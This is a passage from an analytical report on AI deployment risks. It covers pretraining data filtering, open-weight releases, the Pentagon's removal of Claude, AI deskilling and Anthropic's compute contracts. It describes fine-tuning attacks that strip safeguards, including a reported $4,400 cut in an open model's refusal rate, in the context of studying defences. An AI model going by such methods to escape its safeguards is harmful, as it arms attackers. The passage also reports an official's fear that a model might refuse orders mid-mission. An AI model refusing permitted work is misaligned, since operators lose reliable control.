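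The filtered models did about as well as the others on general tests, but no better than chance on the harder of two tests of knowledge related to biological threats. The researchers then attacked them with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on relevant scientific papers, which they withstood more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning can also undo safeguards by accident. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid a leading method called circuit breaking, but it taught the filtered models no dangerous biology. This is useful because companies often fine-tune open models for innocent reasons and may publish the resulting models.

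OpenAI had also filtered the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology collections. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had the full amount, and found no sign that the reduction made gpt-oss worse at biology. Filtering seems to have little effect unless it is thorough.

Even thorough filtering gives limited protection. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) puts the computing cost of one of the 10,000-step attacks at about $50. Suitable text is harder to get. The collection used in the attack, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to produce, and O'Brien, Casper and colleagues think that really dangerous material would be harder to assemble. But only one attacker has to obtain the text, because everyone else can copy the restored model as easily as the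 original.

An attacker may not need to restore the knowledge, because a filtered model can still use dangerous information that it gets from its prompt or a search tool. Adding circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents. The experiments also used small, fairly weak models and multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how a frontier model would behave.

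The method suits facts that appear in relatively few documents. It has not worked well against general tendencies such as producing abusive text. It also looks unpromising against computer attacks, since finding flaws in software takes many of the same skills as writing software, and a developer can hardly filter out programming.

Work published in 2026 has extended the approach without removing these limits. In the protein study, researchers left viral proteins out of the training data for models that predict protein sequences. This made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at handling viral proteins but no worse with other proteins. *DETER* (2026) pursues a related idea, suppressing knowledge during the main training, and *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why defences against malicious fine-tuning erode as training continues. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model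 Risk Management* (2026) still lists resistance to tampering as unsolved, along with realistic testing and ways to monitor models after release.

### Chinese open models in American companies

Many of the most popular open models come from China, and two committees of the US House of Representatives spent seven months investigating how American companies use them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published the joint report on 20 November. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, compared the models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress heard warnings about that equipment in 2012, but carriers went on buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it.

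The investigation covered three companies. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen models in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash, a food delivery company, had made more than trivial use of 25 families of Chinese models, and Anysphere had Composer 2. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer anything, so spending is a poor guide to how common such models are. The committees used downloads instead, and found that Chinese models accounted for 41% of those on the leading site over a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). But engineers download many models just to try them, so downloads are a poor measure of use. In August, *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) found that open weights were still far from the norm in large companies.

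Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported the chairmen's warning that removing the models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. Those figures come from the comparison with Huawei and ZTE. For AI models, the chairmen wrote only that replacing the many modified versions "can take months of work". DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, and that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. Although DoorDash had an interest in appearing independent of Chinese suppliers, its estimate is about AI, unlike the figures from the Huawei and ZTE comparison.

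Removing a model can also be slow for a different reason than removing Huawei equipment was. Carriers could find the equipment but had to send people to replace it. A company can often replace a model remotely, but it first has to know that the model is there, perhaps under another name in software it bought from someone else. Finding a model could therefore take longer than replacing it. The committees' proposed "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, addresses that problem well and would be useful regardless of one's views on China, but it wouldn't help with copies held by people who don't want to declare them.

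Those copies are the more serious concern. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. The developer competes with Zhipu, but the US standards agency NIST also rated the model the most capable open one so far at cyber tasks. According to Bot Mutiny, the committees reported that about $4,400 was enough to cut the model's refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. Zhipu can't add a filter for everyone, as Anthropic could with Fable 5, because it controls only the copies it runs itself.

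### Permanence and marginal risk

A developer that keeps its weights private can still publish them later, but it cannot undo publication. This is a good reason to demand more evidence before publishing weights than before a hosted release. A hosted release can serve partly as a test, because the developer can withdraw the model if the release goes badly. With open weights, any testing that might change the decision has to happen before publication.

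How much more evidence a developer needs before publishing weights depends on the release's marginal risk, which is the extra harm it makes possible beyond what people can already do with existing models. If a similar model is already public, keeping another one private does little to stop an attacker and denies the model to everyone else. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because OpenAI could not intervene after publishing the weights. They concluded that gpt-oss added little, since other open models already scored at or near its level on most of the biology tests.

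The result depended on timing. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Partway through the review, two other Chinese developers published Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, which were competitive with the fine-tuned model. The marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss therefore fell within weeks, although the model's capacity for harm had not changed.

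If every developer reasons this way, small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose each new open model scores three points higher than the last on a test of dangerous ability. Each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but after ten releases the public has a model that scores 30 points higher, without anyone having decided that this was acceptable. Wallace and colleagues saw this problem and warned that developers must also consider absolute risk, meaning everything a model could help someone do, whatever else is available. A fixed limit on dangerous ability would keep dangerous models from the public only if every developer observed it, and Zhipu's release suggests that some will not.

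The marginal-risk argument is therefore sound for a developer that is catching up and weak for one in the lead. The first company to publish a model with a dangerous ability adds that ability to what everyone can use, and later companies can cite its release to justify their own. Withholding the weights mostly delays public access. Yusuf Mahmood, a witness at a House hearing in April 2026, put Chinese frontier models about seven months behind American ones, and the gap between Mythos Preview and Zhipu's model was shorter. A delay of several months can be worthwhile even if the ability eventually becomes public, because it is long enough to repair a lot of vulnerable software, though it is probably too short to prepare for a new biological threat.

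Despite these risks, publishing weights benefits users, partly because it is permanent. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, saw its gross margin fall from about 50% to minus 50% by June 2026 because of what it paid for AI models. The margin turned positive after Harvey built its own model on the open Kimi K3 (Constantin, 2026, *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights*). Outside researchers can examine open weights in ways that a hosted model's developer rarely allows. A hospital with strict privacy rules can run an open model without sending patients' records to anyone.

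A business with its own copy also has no reason to fear a sudden order like the one that took Fable 5 away. If Alibaba changed its terms tomorrow, Airbnb could keep using its current Qwen models, though it might not get the next ones. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Airbnb also runs its copies on a service provider's machines in the United States, so that provider, or a government with power over it, could still interrupt the service. Users must own the computers as well as the files to ensure that no supplier can switch the model off.

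## Building a model into critical work

Owning the files and the computers protects an organisation from its supplier, but the organisation may still have to stop using the model if it makes serious mistakes or somebody with authority forbids its use. By then the organisation has usually built software, approvals and working habits around the model, and replacing those takes much longer than replacing the model.

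The US Defense Department's removal of Claude in 2026 is an unusually well-documented example. On 27 February, President Donald Trump gave the department six months to stop using it. Swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. By some accounts, the department was still using Claude in early October.

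### The layers of dependence

The model call, the request that names the model, is the only part of the system that engineers can change in minutes. Rival developers' models accept and return text in much the same form, so engineers can usually switch between them with little work. Palantir, an American data company that supplies the military, lets its commercial customers pick a model for each task from a catalogue.

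Prompts take longer to adapt to a new model, as users who lost GPT-4o found, and agents are harder still. An agent is a program in which a model takes many steps by itself, such as searching a database, reading the results and deciding what to search for next. If the new model handles one step slightly differently, every later step can go wrong, so engineers have to test the whole sequence again. DoorDash estimated that replacing one embedded model could take up to six months, which gives some idea of how long such work can take.

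A model that does useful work also needs a supply of data. People familiar with the Pentagon's systems told Defense One (*It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools*, 2026) that operators would have to reconfigure the data they fed into the models and work out again how to share data in real time with the intelligence agencies, which also used Claude widely. They gave no separate estimate for this work, but it was part of the three months or more they expected the military to need before it again had such a powerful tool on its classified networks.

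Security certification is probably the slowest layer in a military setting. Reviewers have to approve a system before it can run on a classified network, and hiring more engineers does little to speed up that approval. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said in March that the process could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one, according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office there "takes months and months and months".

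Staff also have habits to unlearn. People who have used Claude for months know which prompts it handles badly and which answers to check twice. Kahn, who studies automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on machines, worries that staff will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones. The heaviest users would be the most exposed because they have adapted their work to Claude most closely. No one has measured how long this adjustment takes, but people learned Claude's weaknesses over months of trial and error and will have to learn the next model's the same way.

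Finally, people may lose the ability to do the job without a model. An organisation may not notice this until it has to work for a time between losing the old model and getting the new one, and training new staff can take years in a skilled profession.

An organisation can work on several layers at once, so the total time can be shorter than the sum of these times. Engineers can adapt prompts while reviewers examine the new model. But they cannot finish that work until they can try the model on the real data, and on a classified network they must wait for approval to do so. Staff also need access to the model before they can get used to it.

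### How the Pentagon came to depend on Claude

Palantir and Anthropic announced in November 2024 that they would bring Claude to classified networks. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, but it did not come to depend on them equally. In February 2026 the models from OpenAI, Google and xAI were available only on unclassified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Axios called Claude the only model on classified systems, while Defense One counted a second, non-frontier model there.

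Claude owed its position partly to being easy to install. A defence official told Defense One that Anthropic's tools were the easiest to install on networks powered by AWS, which supplied the largest part of the department's shared cloud and was already Anthropic's main cloud provider. Anthropic's rivals had built their models around other companies' clouds. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, said Anthropic had also worked harder to win large organisations as customers, and that other AI companies had been less aggressive about sending engineers to work alongside customers.

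The military used Claude largely through the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for analysing intelligence and choosing targets. Maven combines many kinds of information on one map. The US command responsible for the Middle East connected it to 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Image-recognition models mark possible targets in satellite and drone pictures. Claude powered a separate set of tools that let staff ask questions about documents in ordinary language, build assistants for particular jobs and create new functions without writing code.

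CSIS estimated that Maven had roughly 80,000 users by extrapolating from 20,000 in May 2025, using Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. The estimate counts everyone on Maven, including people who may never have used Claude. An anonymous intelligence official credited language models such as Claude with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from image recognition. Outsiders cannot check that figure. In CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, a source familiar with Claude's military uses described its main task more modestly, as sifting and summarising large numbers of intelligence reports faster than an analyst could. Kahn said it had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon.

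The department's leaders recognised this dependence late. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used its model. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael feared that the company might cut off access or that the model might refuse a request during a mission. He took the matter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and recalled it as "a whoa moment for the whole leadership" (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*). In late February the department was reportedly still asking its commands how much they used Anthropic's tools.

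By then the department and Anthropic were in an open dispute. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the department denied wanting either. On 27 February, Trump told most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately but gave the Pentagon six months (Ma, 2026, *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*). Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms linked to foreign adversaries. A federal judge in California blocked the label in August, according to *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026). In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld it in a separate case (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

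### A deadline that moved

Six months from Trump's order would have been 27 August. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) describes how the deadline slipped. On 6 March the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, allowed 180 days for the removal, which moved the deadline to 2 September. On 2 April she issued an almost identical memo that no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk. That memo restarted the 180 days, pushing the deadline to 29 September.

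Passing the order down took more than half of the 180 days. The Air Force took 49 days to issue its own version, which was less than a page long. The Air Force Research Laboratory sent its contractors a notice another 49 days later, on 9 July, though some contractors had heard earlier. The laboratory asked its contractors to find and report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and to remove them all by 1 September.

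Finding every use of the model was a substantial task. Like companies looking for Chinese open models, contractors might not know what was inside the software they had bought.

Davies allowed some use of Claude to continue after the deadline, but only she could grant an exemption, and only "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", for critical work with no viable alternative, according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), the department's electronic intelligence service, was still allowed to use Anthropic's products in August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Senior NSA officials argued that without Anthropic's Mythos model, it would be much harder to find and fix weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems. The department had ordered the removal to protect those systems, so applying the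 order to the NSA could have made them less secure.

### Working through the phase-out

The order came just before the United States went to war with Iran, and the military kept using Claude in operations there. On 17 March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products used in those operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

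The department could easily sign up new suppliers. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. But the department still had to choose among the models and install them. The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026) reported that it began asking 25 "power users" at the start of March which models they preferred. On 8 June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) still described Claude's replacement in Maven as unsettled.

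Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven. Two people familiar with the platform said it used many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to The Star's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026). Jeans and Stone, who covered the rebuilding for Reuters, could not find out how long it would take. Palantir had advertised its software as working with any model, which may well have been true of the platform itself. The platform only has to call the model, but the prompts and workflows on top of it had been made for Claude.

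Some staff delayed replacing Claude. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that people were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to move slowly, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors had to decide whether to switch completely to another supplier or make it easy to switch back.

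Waiting made sense for each office. If the government had dropped the ban in July, an office that had already moved would have paid to leave Claude and perhaps paid again to return. The California ruling in August shows that it was not foolish to hope the ban would end. But everyone who kept building workflows with Claude added to what the department would eventually have to replace. A firm announcement that the ban would stay, whatever happened in court, would have removed much of the reason to wait, but the department could hardly make that promise credible while its lawyers were still arguing the case.

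Units with less invested in Claude could act at once. The US Marine Corps told the defence publisher Janes on 20 March that it would not use Claude within Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*).

Elsewhere, one official said, staff who had used Claude to search large datasets were sometimes doing it by hand in Microsoft Excel. Developers lost Claude Code, and switching tools meant giving up the agents they had built to sift data. Contractors complained that military users had only recently become comfortable with AI. One contractor called Claude the best model and said that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. These complaints come from people who did not want to switch, and most date from the first three weeks, when the replacements were least ready.

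### Forecasts and outcome

On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By 12 October, officials had confirmed that the department no longer used Anthropic's products, according to a BBC report summarised on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (吳, 2026, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*). Progress was also slow on GenAI.mil, the department's portal for everyday AI tools, where ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini only on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

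| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Six months to remove Claude | Trump and Hegseth, 27 February | About 90% had moved after six and a half months; officials confirmed the end of use within seven and a half |
| Three months or longer to regain a comparable tool on classified networks | People familiar with the dispute, in Defense One, February | Maven had a replacement by about midsummer, if Michael is right |
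| Twelve months or longer to replace the capability | The same people | Officials reported the change complete in less time, but published no comparison of capability |
| 12 to 18 months to certify a new system in place of an old one | Saunders, March | Other companies' models were doing most of the classified work within six and a half months |
| More frontier models on GenAI.mil before summer | A defence official, February | They arrived on 31 August |

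The department took longer than its leaders had ordered, but less time than the more pessimistic forecasts predicted. Saunders may have overestimated how long certification would take because he was describing the replacement of a whole system. The department kept Maven and changed the model inside it, which may have needed a smaller review. It also had unusually strong backing from its leaders. His estimate could still be right for a contractor without special priority.

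The 90% figure is hard to interpret because Michael did not say whether he meant 90% of systems, users or requests. Offices probably moved their simplest uses first, in which case the remaining 10% accounted for more than 10% of the work. A workload also counts as moved once another model handles it, even if that model does the job less well or staff have to check its output more often.

### Two accounts of Maven

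Michael also said on 10 September that all the work on Maven and other Palantir software had moved "months ago". The choice of replacement was apparently still open when Tech Times wrote in June, so the move would have happened within a fairly short period in early summer.

According to 吳's summary, however, several sources told the BBC that the military kept using Claude until early October, including in operations against Iran. 吳 describes Claude as deeply integrated into the military's main intelligence and data systems, where it helped organise satellite and drone images and identify possible targets. 吳 does not name Maven in that passage, but the description fits it. A former defence official told the BBC that such tools are not plug-and-play and that removing them after integration is painful.

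The two accounts may be compatible. Michael acknowledged that about a tenth of the classified work had not moved, and some of that work may have supported operations in Iran through other systems. Palantir could also have made another model the standard in Maven while some older workflows still used Claude. Otherwise one side is wrong. Michael spoke on the record and was in a position to know, but he had reason to present the removal as nearly finished. The BBC's sources were anonymous, but there were several, and the department's own September figure supports their main point that use continued after the summer. The date Claude left Maven remains uncertain.

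The date when the whole department stopped using Claude is also less certain than the October confirmation suggests. The NSA, which is part of the department, had permission to use Anthropic's models in August. No public account explains whether the agency had stopped by October or whether officials left it out of their statement.

### The official verdict

Michael said that the change had "been great". He said military users of Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. Even leaving the dispute aside, he said, the department had been wrong to rely on one model, because any supplier might fall behind its rivals and the military would then have been stuck with an inferior tool.

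Users may well have preferred the new models, but the comparison is not quite fair. AI models improve quickly, so people who switch from an older model to a newer one will often be pleased, whoever supplies it. A fairer test would have compared the new ChatGPT with the newest Claude, which the ban kept from most of the department. Michael did not report such a test, or any measurement of how well people worked before and after the change.

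An anonymous official was less positive about the department's tools. The official, who pays for Claude privately, told Vincent that 20 minutes with it at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. But the complaint was mostly about GenAI.mil, where staff could not build agents or connect a model to their inbox. Better connections might have closed much of that gap, whichever model staff used.

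Michael is right about the risk of relying on one model. His own department took six and a half months to move most of its classified work to other models, and it would have had the same trouble if Anthropic had gone bankrupt. Having several approved models should make the next switch considerably faster, because the department won't have to wait for certification. It does less to prepare agents and staff. An agent that has only run on ChatGPT is as closely fitted to ChatGPT as the old ones were to Claude, and the staff who use it know only ChatGPT's mistakes. To keep a real alternative, the department would have to run important work on a second model from time to time, which an exit plan can require.

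His explanation also leaves out the government's decision to remove Claude by a fixed date, during a war. The disruption came from that deadline as well as from the department's dependence on Claude. The department could have kept Claude while it added and tested other models, and hardly anyone would have had to go back to Excel. Officials believed that a supplier with its own limits on military use was a risk worth removing quickly. Whether they were right depends mostly on how likely Claude was to refuse an order at a critical moment.

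No public account gives the total money or staff time that the change took. The department has not published the number of exemptions it granted, and nobody has shown whether its analysis became slower or less accurate while staff worked without Claude. Saunders called the cost of replacement "substantial" without giving a figure. Anthropic says that the supply-chain label cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but that does not measure the department's losses. The $200 million contract does not measure them either, because it was a ceiling on what the department might pay for Claude and did not cover what staff and contractors had built around it.

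### Skills that people stop practising

Staff could fall back on Excel partly because they had been using Claude for only a short time. It had been on classified networks for about 15 months when the order came, so most users had presumably done the same work without it. That would be true of fewer users after five or ten years, because many would have joined the staff after the model was introduced.

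Maven itself is already harder to do without. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using the platform matched the performance of a famously efficient targeting team from the Iraq war. The corps used about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 on the earlier team, according to CSIS. If Maven failed, the smaller team could not do the same work by hand, even if they remembered how, and the department would have to find many more people first.

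Even when the same people stay, they can lose their skill. Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks through the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) examined whether experienced doctors became worse at finding adenomas without the software after they had begun to use it.

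The researchers studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software at the end of 2021. Doctors there then used it for some examinations but not others, depending on the date. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The fall of six percentage points was unlikely to be due to chance and remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

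The result fits the idea that doctors who get used to a machine's prompts look less carefully without them. But the researchers worked from existing records and had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so anything else that changed at the centres that winter could have caused the fall. The later patients might have had fewer adenomas for reasons unrelated to age or sex. The doctors were also busier, and tired or hurried doctors find fewer adenomas. The centres carried out about 1,380 examinations, with and without AI, in the later three months, against 795 in the earlier three.

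Even in examinations with AI, doctors found adenomas in about 25% of patients, compared with 28.4% before the software was introduced. In trials, such software has generally helped doctors find more adenomas. If it helped here too, something other than lost skill probably lowered the detection rates, at least in part. A more convincing study would introduce the software at randomly chosen centres and test doctors at all centres without it over the same months.

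The study also cannot show how long the effect lasts, even if AI caused it. Three months is a short time to forget a skill built over thousands of examinations, so the doctors may only have picked up a habit of waiting for the machine to mark something, which they could drop after a few weeks without it. Losing the skill would be much more serious for a hospital that had to switch its software off, because the doctors would need retraining while patients were still coming in. To find out which had happened, the researchers would have had to remove the software and keep measuring.

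## Contracting for computing power

A developer that switches off its own AI model may have to keep paying for the computers for years, because it had to order them before it knew how many it would need. It can enlarge such an order quickly. Anthropic published the prospectus for its share offering on 26 October 2026 and amended it a week later. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the minimum Anthropic must pay Google for computing rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between the two versions. That contract runs until July 2033.

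### From the model to the power station

AI developers own few of the computers they use. They mostly sign contracts with cloud providers such as Google and Amazon for an agreed amount of computing at an agreed price. The provider then needs chips and a building with electricity to house them, and it often leases the building from a property company. Most of these companies borrow to pay for their part, and lenders prefer to see a signed customer contract first.

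These promises vary widely in length. Anthropic's contracts last from one to 20 years, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Its cloud contracts with Google and Amazon last about seven and ten years. In a newer arrangement called Anthropic Direct, partners find the land, power and buildings, and Anthropic pays $125.2 billion in rent over five years for the computing equipment. Leases on data-centre buildings often last 15 years or more, and utilities that must build new power lines for one customer usually want a long commitment too. Many of Anthropic's own customers, however, can leave with little or no notice, as *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out.

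Companies have to commit to buildings and power first because these take the longest to arrange. Anthropic reserves data-centre space early but delays ordering chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain", according to its prospectus, as quoted in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The delay has some quasi-option value, because Anthropic can see which chips turn out best before it orders. Power is harder to postpone. *甲骨文电话会*, 龙's account of Oracle's call with investors, reports that in September 2026 the cloud company was still applying for an air permit for the fuel cells that would run its New Mexico site.

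Debt makes computing contracts hard to reverse. In June, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described a reported loan deal of about $36 billion. A company set up for the purpose would borrow the money, buy Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic, whose rent would repay the lenders. Broadcom, a chip company that works with Google on the TPU, has separately agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion towards its chip rent. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. If the 9% interest compounds once a year, Anthropic would owe about $1.54 billion after five years for each $1 billion it borrows, even if it had switched the chips off in the first month.

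Suppliers can also fail to deliver. Nscale, a British data-centre company, has promised Anthropic only its "best efforts" to find financing. About $34.9 billion of Anthropic's contract with Lambda, another provider, ends if Lambda cannot lease a building. A customer may therefore be released from a contract because a company further down the supply chain could not borrow, whether or not the customer still wants the computers.

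### How take-or-pay works

Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays a minimum whether or not it uses what it bought. If a developer promises to spend at least $12 billion a year with a cloud provider but uses only $9 billion of computing, it still pays the full $12 billion. Gas companies have long used such contracts to pay for pipelines. In both industries, the supplier spends most of the money before the first delivery and cannot easily get it back, so it wants the buyer to carry some of the risk. In return, the buyer gets a lower price and reserved capacity, which is valuable during a shortage.

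The cost of a short pause depends on how often the companies compare the developer's spending with the contract minimum. The Google and Amazon minimums cover the whole life of each contract. If the companies check only at the end, a developer can use nothing for a month and catch up over the following years without losing money on that contract. If they settle every month, the developer pays for a month of idle machines. A lease is stricter than a multi-year minimum because each rent payment is due whether or not the tenant uses the equipment.

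### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic's prospectus is the fullest public record of such contracts. The amendment filed on 10 November 2026, Anthropic's *S-1/A-2*, put the company's purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The 2 November version gave $895.4 billion.

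Neither total is what Anthropic would owe if it stopped using computing power tomorrow. About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion depended on conditions suppliers had yet to meet, or came from contracts with a right to terminate. Almost all of the $213.8 billion is due after September 2027, so very little of the coming year's bill is in doubt. Newspapers reached different totals from the October version because they counted different things. Forlini arrived at up to $567 billion and Kahn at up to $750 billion.

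The contracts with the largest suppliers are easier to compare. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimums in the 2 November version, and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains how each contract can end.

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | How Anthropic can leave early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and does not put it right |
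| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | If Amazon seriously breaches the contract and does not put it right |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Mid-2033 | If Microsoft does the same, or for any block of capacity it has not delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after fixed periods ending in January and March 2027 |

None of the three cloud contracts lets Anthropic leave because it has found a fault in a model, a government has ordered a model offline or customers have lost interest. The minimums come to $276.2 billion, about 31% of the 2 November total.

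Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months from the end of September 2026 and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Payments after the first year average about $117 billion a year. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate, so it has to keep growing fast to meet its obligations from revenue. Very little of its revenue is guaranteed. About 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, and in June customers had promised only about $10.8 billion of future spending.

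Anthropic can afford these payments for some time. Before its share offering, which closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026), it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly two years of payments at the first year's rate. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans for growth near the tenth percentile of its forecasts, a level it expects to exceed nine times out of ten. He was describing the risks of ordering too much computing power and of losing customers by ordering too little. Planning for slow growth also leaves some room for a pause, but a pause can take away a large part of revenue overnight, while a slow year gives the company time to adjust its next orders.

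### A contract with a way out

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, owns his AI business xAI and rents some of its computers to Anthropic. The contract is much easier to leave than the cloud contracts, though it became harder during 2026. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the June and October terms. In June Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month, and either company could give 90 days' notice after the first three months. By October the price had risen to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and neither company could give its 90 days' notice before January 2027 on one agreement or March 2027 on the other. The earliest Anthropic could leave therefore moved from early November 2026 to early April 2027 for one agreement and the end of May 2027 for the other.

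PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) points out that SpaceX, a direct competitor, has the same right to terminate the contract as Anthropic. Musk wrote in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. The clause lets Anthropic give up computers it doesn't need, but it also lets SpaceX take away computers Anthropic does need, with only three months to find others.

Anthropic also pays for this flexibility. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than comparable computing under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic did not name the supplier, but Bloomberg reported that it is SpaceX's largest customer, which paid SpaceX about $5.03 billion that quarter, so much of the short-term spending may have gone to SpaceX. This spending and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations were the two main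 reasons Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third.

The price difference probably overstates the cost of flexibility. Anthropic was buying in a hurry during a shortage and would likely have paid extra for quick delivery even without a right to leave. Still, the difference fits Collingridge's point that keeping options open is usually expensive.

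OpenAI's largest known contract is harder to judge because its exit terms are not public. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years. The contract might be as firm as Anthropic's with Amazon, or much of it might depend on Oracle finishing buildings and OpenAI wanting them. If OpenAI had to stop using a model, nobody outside the two companies could say how much it would still owe. This uncertainty also affects Oracle's lenders, and LeMagIT's *Oracle arrive à revendre des capacités de GPU vieilles de 4 ans* (2026) reports that financiers are worried about Oracle's "hidden" debts. Anthropic's terms became public only because it sold shares, which requires an American company to describe its major obligations.

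### How companies got out in 2026

Several AI companies withdrew from computing deals in 2026, in quite different ways. The cheapest was to turn down an expansion. OpenAI uses a large data centre in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle fills with computers and the company Crusoe develops. Bloomberg Law's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reported that the two companies dropped plans to expand it in March after long negotiations over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Meta soon began considering a lease on the expansion site, with help from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, which wanted a tenant that would fill the buildings with its products.

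Dropping the Abilene expansion reduced the computing capacity OpenAI would get later, but OpenAI kept using the capacity it already had there. By September, Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings, and OpenAI had trained its GPT-6 Astra model at the site.

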